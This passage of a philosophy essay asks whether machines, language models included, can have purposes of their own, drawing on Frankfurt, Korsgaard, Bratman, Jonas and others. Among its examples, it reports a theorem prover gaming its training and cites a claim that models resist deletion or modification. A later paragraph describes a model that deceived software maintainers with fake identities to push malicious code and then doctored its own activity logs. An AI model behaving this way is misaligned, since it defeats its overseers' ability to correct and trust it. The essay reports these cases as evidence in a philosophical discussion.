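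Dennett agreed that natural selection has no mind. The title of his paper *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) comes from a critic who, in 1868, was appalled by the idea that, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thought this was exactly what Darwin had discovered, because a process without understanding can produce eyes and wings that are plainly *for* something.

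Dennett is right that a thing can have a function without a designer, but Fodor's reply still weakens the comparison. A derived purpose, by definition, comes from a maker or user. Natural selection is neither, except as a figure of speech, so the robot's ends are derived but human ends are not. People are also often indifferent to passing on their genes, as when they use contraception, adopt children or become celibate priests.

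However, this difference may not help a defender of the contention much. The theorem prover mentioned earlier learned to look for the easiest conjecture on its list. Its designers didn't want this and would have prevented it if they had noticed. If a goal is one's own whenever no maker intended it, this program acquired a goal of its own through a flaw in its training. Few people who deny that machines have purposes would accept this.

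The same problem arises for things that form by accident. Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and happens to assemble an exact copy of the sleeper's robot. The copy has no maker and no passenger, but it looks for fuel and avoids danger in the same way. It would be strange if the copy had purposes of its own and the original did not, when they are identical in every part.

### A life planned before birth

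A thought experiment by the American philosopher Alfred Mele tests the idea on a human being who has a designer. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), he imagined a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She lives in a deterministic universe, in which the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Diana knows all of this, so she assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, and places it in a woman called Mary. The egg grows into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks carefully, decides what is best to do, and does it, which brings about Diana's event.

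Mele used the case to set out an argument about free will. It starts from the intuition that Ernie is not responsible for his action, since Diana planned it before he was born. The next premise is that Ernie does not differ in any relevant way from anybody else in a deterministic universe, whose actions also follow from events before their birth. The conclusion is that nobody in such a universe acts freely. Mele did not commit to this conclusion. Many philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism reject the intuition and hold that Ernie is as responsible as anyone else.

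Whoever is right about responsibility, it seems clear that Ernie has purposes. Suppose Diana wanted a bridge in a certain place, and Ernie builds it so he can visit his sister across the river. The bridge serves Diana's purpose, but Ernie has never heard of her and cares about seeing his sister. If Diana had not existed and the same egg had formed naturally, his life would have been the same. A designer's plan therefore doesn't prevent a person from having ends of his own, even though the plan was supposed to be the difference between an engineer and evolution.

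A defender can answer that Ernie is a living man with feelings, and that Diana merely arranged for him to exist. This is plausible, but the defender has then given up the argument from origins. If Ernie has his own purposes because he is alive and can feel, then machines lack them because they are not alive or can't feel, and it no longer matters that people set their goals.

### Upbringing and brainwashing

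Most people have no designer like Diana, but they are raised by adults who usually have definite hopes for how they will turn out. Children acquire a language, manners and often a religion from these adults before they can judge any of them. The British philosopher Galen Strawson argued in the 1990s that nobody could escape such influences completely. To choose your own character, you would need values to guide the choice, and to be responsible for those values, you would have had to choose them using still earlier values, and so on forever. If a person's goal is their own only when nothing outside them produced it, then nobody has a goal of their own.

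Still, some outside influences seem to make a goal less one's own. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele described two philosophy professors, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but values other things more. Their dean wants more publications, so he has Beth secretly brainwashed overnight until her values match Ann's. In the morning she happily throws herself into her work.

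Mele thought that Ann's devotion is her own in a way that Beth's is not, although both women now want the same things and feel the same way about them. The brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to weigh up her values and replaced values she already had. The mathematics student, by contrast, could resist her parents, and nobody brainwashed her into agreeing with them.

Brainwashing is a more worrying comparison for machines than upbringing. A new language model's first training is more like a baby's inheritance than like Beth's brainwashing, because the model has no earlier values for its developers to override. But if the developers dislike the goals it ends up with, they can retrain it without persuading it of anything. If Diana came back every night to correct any of Ernie's wants that had drifted from her plan, many people would begin to doubt that his purposes were his own.

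This is probably the best argument a defender can make from the role of designers, but it concerns their continuing control more than the origin of the goals. It also can't show that machines *never* have purposes of their own, because control can end. The sleeper can't correct the survival robot for centuries, and a company that trains a model can go bankrupt after other people have copied the model. If a designer's control were the only obstacle, the robot's goals would become its own as soon as the sleeper closed the capsule, even though nothing in the robot had changed.

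## Whether reflection makes an end one's own

If it doesn't matter who first gave an agent an end, perhaps it matters how the agent regards that end now. The mathematics student did not choose mathematics, but she has thought about it since and wants to continue. Several philosophers have tried to define what an agent must do to make an end its own, whoever supplied it. They were thinking about people, but their definitions don't exclude an agent just because it had a designer.

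### Frankfurt on desires about desires

In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they have desires about their own desires. A hungry person on a diet, for example, may want food but also want to act on her desire to lose weight instead. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a desire about which desire to act on.

Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to stay clean to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own", as quoted in course notes from Pomona College. The willing addict is happy with his craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he lost it. The third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may want both to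 take the drug and to stay clean, but he has no preference about which desire wins.

All three addicts take the drug, but only the willing addict has made taking it an end of his own, even though he couldn't stop if he wanted to. As the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, the willing addict is responsible for taking the drug but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he approves of the desire he acts on. On this account, an end can be one's own even if one can't give it up, so a machine's inability to stop pursuing its goal doesn't by itself show that it has no purpose of its own.

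At fifteen, the student studied mathematics to keep the peace at home, and she probably wished this motive influenced her less. Now she wants to do mathematics and is glad that she wants to.

In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson asked why desires about desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. A person could be a wanton about them too, indifferent to which one prevails, unless she also had third-order desires, then fourth-order ones, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Watson called this arbitrary, in a passage that Peeters quotes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

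In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, which Peeters also quotes, Frankfurt conceded that his first answer had been "terribly obscure". His new answer used the example of someone who adds up a column of figures, checks the total, and can then check the check. She stops when she is confident that another check would give the same result, and stopping there is not arbitrary. Similarly, a person can stop asking whether she approves of a desire once she is confident that she would go on approving of it. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt solved the regress, but argues that his solutions are not enough to explain what makes someone a person.

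Frankfurt (2005) set a weaker requirement in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*. He held that people make an attitude their own by accepting it, even "in weary resignation". Mathematics would then be the student's own even if she accepted it only because she was too tired to keep resisting her parents. This requirement seems too weak, but the same lectures describe a more demanding attitude, which Frankfurt called caring.

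For Frankfurt, to care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and to be ready to revive the desire if it fades. Someone who idly flicks a crumb off a table wants to do it and doesn't mind wanting to, but she doesn't care about it in this sense, because she wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. The student would meet Frankfurt's condition if she noticed after a dull year that number theory interested her less, and joined a seminar to get her interest back.

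Frankfurt thought that people get their final ends from what they love, and that they can't start or stop loving something just by deciding to. In his view, to love something is to be unable to help counting its good as a reason to act, which doesn't require any particular feeling. A machine might meet that definition, but he also thought that having a goal depends on being able to step back from one's own consciousness and observe it. He held that an insect that dodges a hand behaves intelligently but has nothing it regards as a goal. The target-seeking torpedo would lack a goal for the same reason.

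### Approval that somebody else implanted

Beth, the professor whose dean had her brainwashed into loving philosophy, wholeheartedly approves of her new devotion and would fight to keep it, so on Frankfurt's definition it is her own. This consequence is awkward, but Frankfurt accepted consequences of this kind. He said that what counts is how people manage themselves now, however they came to have their attitudes. He thought even blind chance could give someone the inner harmony he called free will.

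ClassicalU's *Essential Philosophy Lesson 23* (2019), a lecture outline, makes the same objection about hypnosis, which might make a person responsible for a crime that someone else put into his head. The objection is serious because if the dean can implant Beth's love of philosophy, he can also implant her approval of it, and then it is hard to see how her approval could make the love hers.

A defender of Frankfurt can answer that everyone's standards come from somewhere. The student judges mathematics by standards she got from teachers and books, and nobody thinks this makes her approval worthless. But unlike Beth, the student always had other values that could give her grounds to object. It therefore seems reasonable to strengthen Frankfurt's condition by requiring that the agent had a real chance to reject the end, using values not acquired along with it.

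On this version, the student's years of resentment help make mathematics her own. Beth may eventually meet the condition too, if her other interests return and she still chooses philosophy.

A language model has more trouble meeting this condition, because the training that gives it a goal may also give it the standards by which it judges that goal. If developers train a model to be helpful and to speak well of helpfulness, its approval is very little evidence that the goal is its own. The evidence would be stronger if the model could find fault with something its training had encouraged.

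### Korsgaard on acting from principle

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Immanuel Kant, also starts from the human ability to step back. An animal that wants something goes after it, but a person can notice the desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. Having the desire doesn't settle the question, so the person needs a principle. In lectures in the 1990s, Korsgaard argued that our principles express what she called a practical identity, a description under which we value ourselves, such as being someone's friend or a member of a profession. For example, a psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because she sees doing so as part of being a psychiatrist.

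For Korsgaard, an end is one's own when one pursues it on a principle one can endorse. Acting on such principles turns a collection of impulses into a single agent. On this view, no one who can reflect can be what Frankfurt calls a wanton. Someone who always follows the desire of the moment is treating that desire as a good enough reason, which is already a principle, though a poor one.

Suppose the student finds a gap in a proof the night before a deadline. She would like to hide it and go to bed, but she stays up because she could not hide it and still be the mathematician she values being. Her parents may have led her toward that identity, but she now holds herself to it.

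In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asked why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it might just watch the rest of the mind believe and act. Korsgaard answers that people don't have that option, because they have to do something, and even deciding to do nothing is a decision. David Enoch raised a related objection in 2006. Even if agents do need principles, someone could ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", which closely resembles an agent but doesn't aim to make itself one.

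Defenders of Korsgaard can reply that anyone who asks this is already looking for reasons, as agents do. This is a good reply for people, but it is weaker for a language model, which might produce a discussion of reasons without ever having to decide anything. Enoch's term "shmagent" might fairly describe such a model.

Her demand for unity is also open to question. Millgram disputes the common view that agents are mostly unified and that disunity is a defect. Even if the student loved proofs, despised academic careers and never reconciled the two, she would still have purposes of her own.

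### Bratman on plans and policies

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, starts from planning, which is more ordinary than self-examination. People make plans in advance and leave out most of the details. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes how these partial plans settle some questions, raise others about means, and rule out options that don't fit. If the student plans to finish her thesis by June, she no longer has to ask each morning whether to work on it, but she has to find out which lemmas she needs, and she can't spend April away at sea.

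People also adopt policies about their own reasoning. According to *Structures of Agency*, a review of Bratman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman used this simple idea to explain autonomy and self-governance. The student might have a policy of ignoring prestige when she chooses a problem. She would still be drawn to a famous conjecture, but she wouldn't treat its fame as a reason to choose it.

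In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman added that people see themselves as agents who last through time and who begin, develop and complete projects. On his account, an end is an agent's own when policies that hold the agent's life together over time support it. This role gives the policies their authority, so they don't need approval from a higher desire, and the account avoids Watson's regress.

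One problem is that a person's plans don't always reflect what he endorses. An addict who hates his addiction may skillfully arrange his supply weeks in advance. Bratman can reply that planning to get the drug is different from having a policy of treating the craving as a good reason to take it. The unwilling addict has no such policy, and may have the opposite one.

It is also unclear why anyone should stick to a policy just because she once adopted it. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman admits that the practical benefits of being a planner don't fully explain why someone should be consistent in a particular case. He adds that the norms of planning reflect what it takes to govern oneself, both at a moment and over time. This may not persuade the few people who have no interest in governing themselves.

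An implanted policy is less of a problem for Bratman than implanted approval is for Frankfurt. Beth's new policies have not yet organised anything on her first morning, but after ten years they will have shaped her friendships, her books and her choice of where to live. By then, the claim that her work is not really hers will be much less convincing.

### Boden's degrees of autonomy

Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, treated autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas the accounts above mostly divide agents into those that have made an end their own and those that haven't. She began with American workers who had told the writer Studs Terkel that their jobs made them feel like machines. Several said, "I'm a robot." They assumed that machines and autonomy are opposites, and Boden thought this assumption could harm people who came to believe they were machines.

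She argued that three things make behaviour more autonomous:

- It depends on the creature's own past, and not only on its present surroundings.
- The mechanisms that control it developed within the creature, and nobody imposed them from outside.
- The creature can reflect on those mechanisms and change them in the light of its wider concerns.

A program that simulates flocking birds shows how a machine could have some of the second. Each simulated bird, or "Boid", keeps a minimum distance from other objects, matches the average velocity of its neighbours, and moves towards the centre of the group around it. When the flock meets an obstacle, it splits, flows round it and rejoins. The programmer wrote these three rules but no rule for how the flock as a whole should move.

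But the Boids can't reflect on what they are doing. To explain reflection, Boden looked to older AI programs that plan at several levels, because she thought that conscious deliberation involves one level of the mind monitoring another. She concluded that AI helps explain how human autonomy is possible. A mechanism in the brain would not make the student's choices any less her own. On Boden's scale, the student is also more autonomous now than she was at fifteen, which sounds right.

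Boden's earlier essay is compatible with her 2018 statement that nothing matters to a computer, because the essay is about what controls behaviour and the statement is about whether success or failure matters. A machine could do well on all three of her measures without caring whether it succeeded.

The 1993 essay weakens her later point that some human's goals always explain a computer's goals. If control can develop partly inside a machine, human goals may explain some of its behaviour well and some poorly. The programmer's wish to simulate birds explains why the Boids exist, but we need the three rules to explain why they passed the obstacle on both sides.

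### A language model that criticises its instructions

Imagine that a university has a language model check 2,000 old proofs over two weeks, with instructions to approve as many as possible. On the first day, the model writes that these instructions reward haste, and that it would rather leave a proof unapproved than approve one it hasn't followed. It saves this policy in a notes file and reads the file before each proof. On the tenth day, it spends six hours on one lemma and then declines to approve it.

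This looks a lot like the student with the gap in her proof, but the model's words are weak evidence by themselves. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) cites phrases that create an impression of self-determination, such as "I cannot agree with them". In another example, a user asked a model how it makes judgment calls and added, "What guides you?" A model that learned from human writing will probably answer as a person would, whether or not anything guides it in the way the question assumes.

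To meet Frankfurt's condition, the model would need a preference about its own inclinations that affects what it does. Suppose it notices that it tends to accept any step beginning with "clearly", and starts to work through each of those steps twice. When somebody deletes this rule from the notes, it notices the old tendency and writes the rule again. That would be fairly close to caring. If the model deplored its haste but kept approving proofs at the same rate, or came to admire haste as soon as a user praised speed, it would only appear to care. Failing to change wouldn't prove that the model didn't care, since the unwilling addict also fails, but he at least struggles against his desire for the drug.

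*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* treats this kind of self-reflection as a condition of being a person. In January 2025, its author, Francis Rhys Ward, knew of no work that had tested for it in AI systems and thought it unclear whether any system was capable of it. He did cite an experiment in which models trained to make high-risk decisions could describe this tendency, although nothing in the training examples had mentioned it. An agent has to notice an inclination before it can approve or disapprove of it, but a wanton could also notice its own inclinations.

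*Against Coercion* (2026) claims that current models try to avoid deletion or modification. A system is more likely to reach almost any goal if nobody changes the goal, so a model could resist modification for purely instrumental reasons, without any attitude to the goal itself. Its resistance therefore doesn't prove that it wants to keep wanting what it wants.

Korsgaard's condition concerns the model's criticism of its instructions. The model did not treat "I was told to" as a sufficient reason, and it gave a principle for departing from its instructions. To meet the condition, it has to apply that principle even when doing so is inconvenient, for instance to a proof by a famous mathematician or one it wrote itself. If a user could get the model to write an equally good defence of approving everything, and the model then acted on that defence instead, it had stated the principle without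 being committed to it.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that models conform to norms without understanding them, in the sense that they could not produce similar norms themselves. The model in the example wrote its own policy, but it had surely read many warnings against approving unchecked work. The student also learned her standards from other people, though, and a test that only the inventor of a norm can pass would exclude nearly everyone.

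It is also hard to say which agent the principle unifies. The same trained model may be running in thousands of other conversations, and may be arguing for haste in some of them. The two-week run is a better candidate than the trained model, because the policy has organised only that run.

Bratman's condition is the easiest for the model to meet. The model's policy settles what to do with hard proofs, rules out shortcuts and lasts for the whole job. The policy is stored as text, but this need not be a problem. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents whose memories are text files recording what they have observed and what they want, and argues that on many philosophical accounts such agents can have beliefs and desires.

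But the model may just be obeying a document. Researchers could test this by secretly changing the policy to "approve every third proof". The student would not start approving every third proof because someone changed the note above her desk. If the model follows the new policy as faithfully as the old one, it will probably follow anything it finds in the file. If it objects that the new policy makes no sense and conflicts with its earlier decisions, then its support for the original policy depends on more than one line of text.

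Even if the model passed these tests, it would have questioned only how to check proofs, not whether to check them at all. An essay in Aeon on whether machines could have souls defines autonomy as the capacity to question one's motivations, including which goals to pursue. The essay argues that machines could become wise and creative without autonomy, but that people should try to build machines that have it.

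Many people never question their main occupation, and their ends are still their own. But they could question it without being asked, perhaps on a bad day or after a death in the family. According to *Against Coercion*, most publicly available language models can't start anything unprompted, because developers designed them to respond to requests. The paper finds no barrier in principle to models acting on their own initiative and predicts that future systems will.

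### New goals on the way to old ones

An agent may also acquire ends of its own without examining the ones it already has. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, start from the idea that every autonomous system gets its first goals from a designer or, metaphorically, from nature. Agents differ from other autonomous systems because they develop new goals while pursuing those first ones. Their individual history, abilities and surroundings influence which goals they form. For example, some octopuses have learned to hunt alongside certain fish and may then set out to find those fish.

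The student fits this model well. While pursuing good marks, she acquired an interest in number theory that she would keep if marks no longer mattered. The octopus is a weaker case, because it presumably looks for fish only to eat. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't require the new goal to outlast the old one, so purely instrumental ends can meet their condition. A theorem prover already has such an end when it tries to prove a lemma.

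Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what the models should learn and how. But they thought there was a case for calling the computer characters in the simulated town of Smallville genuine agents within the simulation. A language model controlled each character, and the character's actions depended on its own memories and plans. The characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made events up, however.

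Later systems have more freedom. The Claude agents that searched for enzymes in 2026 had to decide for themselves what was interesting, and one of them pursued an unexpected pattern in the DNA. Pursuing it was a new goal in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's sense, but it still served the search that Anthropic had requested. An agent would give better evidence of having its own purpose if it kept returning to the pattern in later work, when doing so no longer helped with the assigned task.

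That would require a memory that outlasts the task. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* suggests that agents could develop a more stable self if they kept what they had learned across updates. The proof-checking model has its policy for two weeks and loses it if the university then deletes the notes, whereas the projects Bratman described can take up much of a life. But a person with severe amnesia can still want to finish the letter she is writing, so a short memory limits how large an agent's purposes can be but doesn't show that it has none.

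## Whether purpose requires a living body and feeling

The proof-checking model might pass every test of reflection and still have nothing at stake. If it approves a bad proof, the university suffers, but the model keeps running as before. Several philosophers and biologists think such a machine therefore can't have a purpose of its own. In their view, things can go well or badly only for a being that has to keep itself in existence, and living things are the only such beings we know of.

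Their argument is about need. The claim that purpose requires feeling is a different one, since a bacterium needs sugar but may feel nothing.

### Kant on organisms and watches

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant compared organisms with watches. Each wheel in a watch is there to turn another, but no wheel makes another wheel, and a broken watch doesn't mend itself. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant used the term "natural purpose" for a thing whose parts produce one another in this way. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) translates his description of a natural purpose as "both cause and effect of itself".

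A watch serves someone who wants to know the time, while the parts of a tree serve the tree itself. Kant distinguished this second kind of purpose from mere usefulness, and he rejected the view that rivers exist so that people can travel on them.

Kant thought people can't make sense of organisms without treating them as purposeful, but that this is a fact about how our minds work and leaves open what organisms are really like. He also doubted that any future Newton could explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. Many later biologists kept only the part of his view that suited them, treating talk of purpose as convenient shorthand and mechanism and natural selection as the real explanation. Weber and Varela, who relied heavily on Jonas, wanted to show that the purposes of organisms are real.

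### Jonas on metabolism and need

Jonas had objected that a torpedo has no stake in hitting its target. He thought metabolism gives living things such a stake. An organism survives by taking in new matter, making it part of itself and getting rid of the old, whereas a stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter. Jonas pointed out that an organism that became no more than the sum of its present matter would be dead.

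A bacterium swimming towards sugar has a freedom that a stone lacks, because it doesn't depend on any particular molecules, but it has to keep finding new ones or die. Jonas called this "needful freedom". Because the bacterium can stop existing if it fails to act, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whereas nothing is good or bad for a stone. He suggested that nothing in the universe had value until there were living things that could die.

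A candle flame is a problem for Jonas's account. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if the wax runs out. The matter in the flame changes constantly while its form stays much the same, yet few people would say that wax matters to the flame. Jonas's defenders need a stricter description of what organisms do that excludes flames.

### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living systems by what they called autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which in turn continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in space. A bacterium's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. If either fails, so does the other. A flame isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't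 make its own wick or wax and has no membrane.

Maturana and Varela originally said that living systems have no purposes and that observers read purposes into them. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, which appeared the year after his death, he and Weber argued that a system that produces itself already has one basic purpose, which is to go on being that system, and that this gives its surroundings a significance they would otherwise lack. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive.

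The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a gap in this argument. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a bacterium either goes on producing itself or dies. That gives us a difference between life and death, but a starving bacterium and a well-fed one are equally alive, so it doesn't explain why one state is worse than the other. Suppose a bacterium has 40 units of energy, loses 5 a minute and dies if it falls to 10. It has

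(40 − 10) / 5 = 6 minutes

to live. A system that was merely autopoietic could carry on unchanged for all six minutes. Di Paolo argued that an organism also has to notice that it is drifting towards the limit and do something about it in time. He called this adaptivity. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe additions like this one as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps even departures from it.

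The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by comparing the concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tends to keep swimming in the same direction. If not, it soon tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, and that mutants that can't digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it.

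A defender can call these mistakes because galactose does not benefit the mutant, however its receptors respond, and by that standard the mutant has gone wrong. A sceptic can say that the steering works like a thermostat and does not respond to what the bacterium needs. Adler's results are consistent with both descriptions. Some bacteria also steer partly by their internal energy level, which is closer to what Di Paolo had in mind.

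### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned these ideas into a definition of agency with three conditions that researchers can apply to any system. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) later applied them to language models such as ChatGPT.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system makes the boundary between itself and its surroundings | It produces its own membrane and the chemistry inside | People build and maintain it, and its own activity neither produces nor changes it |
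| Normativity: its own survival sets the standard of success | Sugar keeps it alive and poison can kill it | Developers choose its training objective, and a bad answer doesn't endanger it |
| Interactional asymmetry: it actively regulates its dealings with the world | It swims towards sugar and absorbs it | It mainly reacts to prompts, although planning, memory and tools give it more control |

The third condition excludes help from others. When a nurse moves a hospital patient, the movement serves the patient's needs, but the patient hasn't acted.

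Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents, though they don't regard the models as trivial. They compare a language model to a library that talks. A model trained on human writing produces text with the structure of purposeful work but, in their view, has no concern for reaching a goal.

Their claim that models can find errors in earlier answers when asked, but never notice them unprompted, is out of date. Models trained to reason at length now often stop partway through an answer, mark a step as wrong and go back. But the main argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because a program can detect that it has missed a target without having anything at stake in hitting it.

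The definition leaves room for agents that aren't alive. Barandiaran and colleagues state that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that none of the conditions mentions life, and she argues that this approach can show agency in systems that include people among their parts. On this account, ChatGPT is not an agent because of how it is organised, so a machine organised differently might be one.

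### Organisms and algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can be an agent, even inside a robot, because algorithms differ from organisms in three ways.

- Organisms make themselves. Their main goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it to them. People supply both an algorithm's goal and the computing environment in which it runs.
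- Organisms have no separate hardware and software. Engineers keep the two apart so that one program can run on many computers. In a cell, enzymes read the genes, but the genes also carry the code for those enzymes, which work only once they have folded into the right shape in the cell's carefully regulated interior.
- Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what their problems are. An algorithm's "small world" contains only data and rules that somebody has already defined.

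Because of these differences, Jaeger thought algorithms could not use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguity or find new ways to represent what they know, and he saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon. He accepted that they can reason, solve problems, learn and beat people at long mathematical proofs, so the solutions to Erdős's problems don't contradict him. He also expected AI to rely on people for its effects on the physical world, and considered it extremely unlikely that a general AI would escape its computing environment.

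The results since then are mixed. Researchers designed several tests of common sense to be hard for computers. In a typical question, the computer must work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have passed the best-known tests of this kind. If Jaeger replied that the models only mimic common sense, no test result could count against his prediction.

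The closest test of ill-defined problems is ARC-AGI-3, which puts players into unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the aim themselves. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best score of any leading AI model in the spring was 0.5%. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version. This is a large improvement on what looks very much like an ill-defined problem, but the designers fixed each game's winning condition in advance, so it may still be a small world in Jaeger's sense. The agents that wrote poor papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment are better evidence for his view, because they had to judge for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing.

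His forecast that AI would stay contained has been the least accurate. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a security test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several fake identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also took unauthorised action against a real company.

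None of this refutes Jaeger's main claim that people supply an algorithm's final goals. By Fourie's account, Mythos 5 deceived people to achieve the goal it had been given. But the failed forecasts weaken the link Jaeger drew between being alive and what a system can do. If a program can behave in these ways without being alive, then seeing animals behave in these ways no longer shows that the behaviour requires having something at stake.

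### Whether purpose needs feeling

Boden held that only living things have needs and that a computer's goals involve no feeling. These are separate claims, because a bacterium is alive but may feel nothing. Jaeger thinks a bacterium is an agent even though it has no mental representations. Weber and Varela call all life subjective, but they define subjectivity as an organism's interest in continuing to exist, which a bacterium could perhaps have without any sensations.

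If an unfeeling bacterium has a purpose, purpose doesn't require feeling. Someone could consistently hold that purpose requires both life and feeling, but they would have to deny that the bacterium has a purpose, and the argument from metabolism was supposed to work for the simplest organisms.

Some philosophers define agency without mentioning feeling. According to Fourie, Christian List counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, has others that represent how it would like them to be, and can act on both. On this definition, firms and courts are agents, and an electronic system could be one. Lavazza (2018), in *Human Beings and Robots*, accepts that a smart robot can have states that are about things, although it is probably not conscious. But he thinks people are directed towards ends in a way that robots, for now, are not.

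The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objected to such accounts of firms, arguing that purposes literally exist only in the conscious minds of individual people and that we describe a firm *as if* it had them. A similar claim about disappointment seems right, since a firm that loses a contract doesn't feel sad. His claim about purpose is less clearly right, because a firm can pursue a strategy that none of its employees would have chosen alone.

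Boden's best example was Kasparov's devastation after losing to Deep Blue. But Kasparov wanted to win before he felt devastated, so the feeling is better seen as evidence of his purpose than as the purpose itself. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined "Vulcans", conscious beings who feel no pleasure, pain or other emotion. A Vulcan could still devote its life to science. If this is possible, purpose doesn't require emotion, although it might still require consciousness.

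Experiments on rats also suggest that wanting something differs from enjoying it. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brains. The rats stopped looking for food and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But they licked their lips as much as normal rats do when researchers put sugar in their mouths, so they apparently still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it. Lip-licking is only an indirect sign of pleasure, and the experiment doesn't show that a creature could want something without being conscious.

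Conscious Entities, the blog that replied to Boden in 2018, set out a dilemma for anyone who thinks that felt experience is the source of human motives. If the feeling of hunger helps make people eat, it is part of the natural chain of causes, and a machine could in principle have it too. If it doesn't, it can't explain why people eat. The first inference is a little hasty. Digestion is also part of the natural chain of causes, but a computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything, and feeling might depend on living tissue in a similar way. Nobody has shown that it does, so anyone who says that machines *cannot* have purposes because they cannot feel is assuming an answer to an unsolved problem about consciousness.

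### Theorems and hunger strikes

Survival may explain everything a bacterium does, but it doesn't explain why a mathematics student skips dinner to finish a proof in number theory that won't help her survive. Some people have purposes that go directly against their survival. In 1981, Bobby Sands, an Irish republican prisoner, died after refusing food for 66 days in a campaign for political status. He failed completely if success meant staying alive, but he had chosen a different standard of success.

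Jaeger responds in a footnote that inclusive fitness explains most cases of self-sacrifice. Genes for helping relatives can spread even if they harm the helper, because the relatives probably carry the same genes. In the simplest version, this happens when

r × b > c,

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an r of one half. An animal that gives up its life to save three siblings therefore meets the condition, since ½ × 3 is more than 1, but one that saves a single sibling does not. For strangers, r is about zero. A hunger strike on behalf of a political movement doesn't fit this pattern well. Even when the condition holds, it explains how a tendency evolved, which is different from what the animal or person is trying to do.

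Jonas also thought survival was too narrow a standard. If lasting as long as possible were all that mattered, he argued, life should never have started. A stone outlasts any animal. He thought the kind of being that survives also matters. That view can account for someone who would rather die than betray a cause, but it means we can't tell from metabolism which purposes a being will have.

Barandiaran and Almendros add more detail, arguing that in animals with nervous systems, habits also form a network that sustains itself. Acting on a habit strengthens it, habits support one another, and together they make up an identity that a person will act to preserve. They use their own work as an example. Someone who identifies as a philosopher wants to make a good contribution and struggles to get the sentences right. Similarly, each evening the student spends on number theory makes her more of a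 mathematician, and publishing a proof with a gap would threaten that identity but not her life.

This explains human purposes much better than survival alone does, but it makes the living body less important. If a self-sustaining network of habits can set standards of its own, a machine might have one too. The language model that Barandiaran and Almendros describe does not, because answering questions leaves it unchanged. The proof-checking model with its notes file comes a little closer, since its earlier entries affect its later decisions, which lead to new entries. Someone who thinks purpose requires a living body can reply that the student's habits depend on a brain that has to keep itself alive. They do, but a program depends on its hardware too, and it isn't clear why habits should count only if what supports them is alive.

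### Whether mattering is a projection

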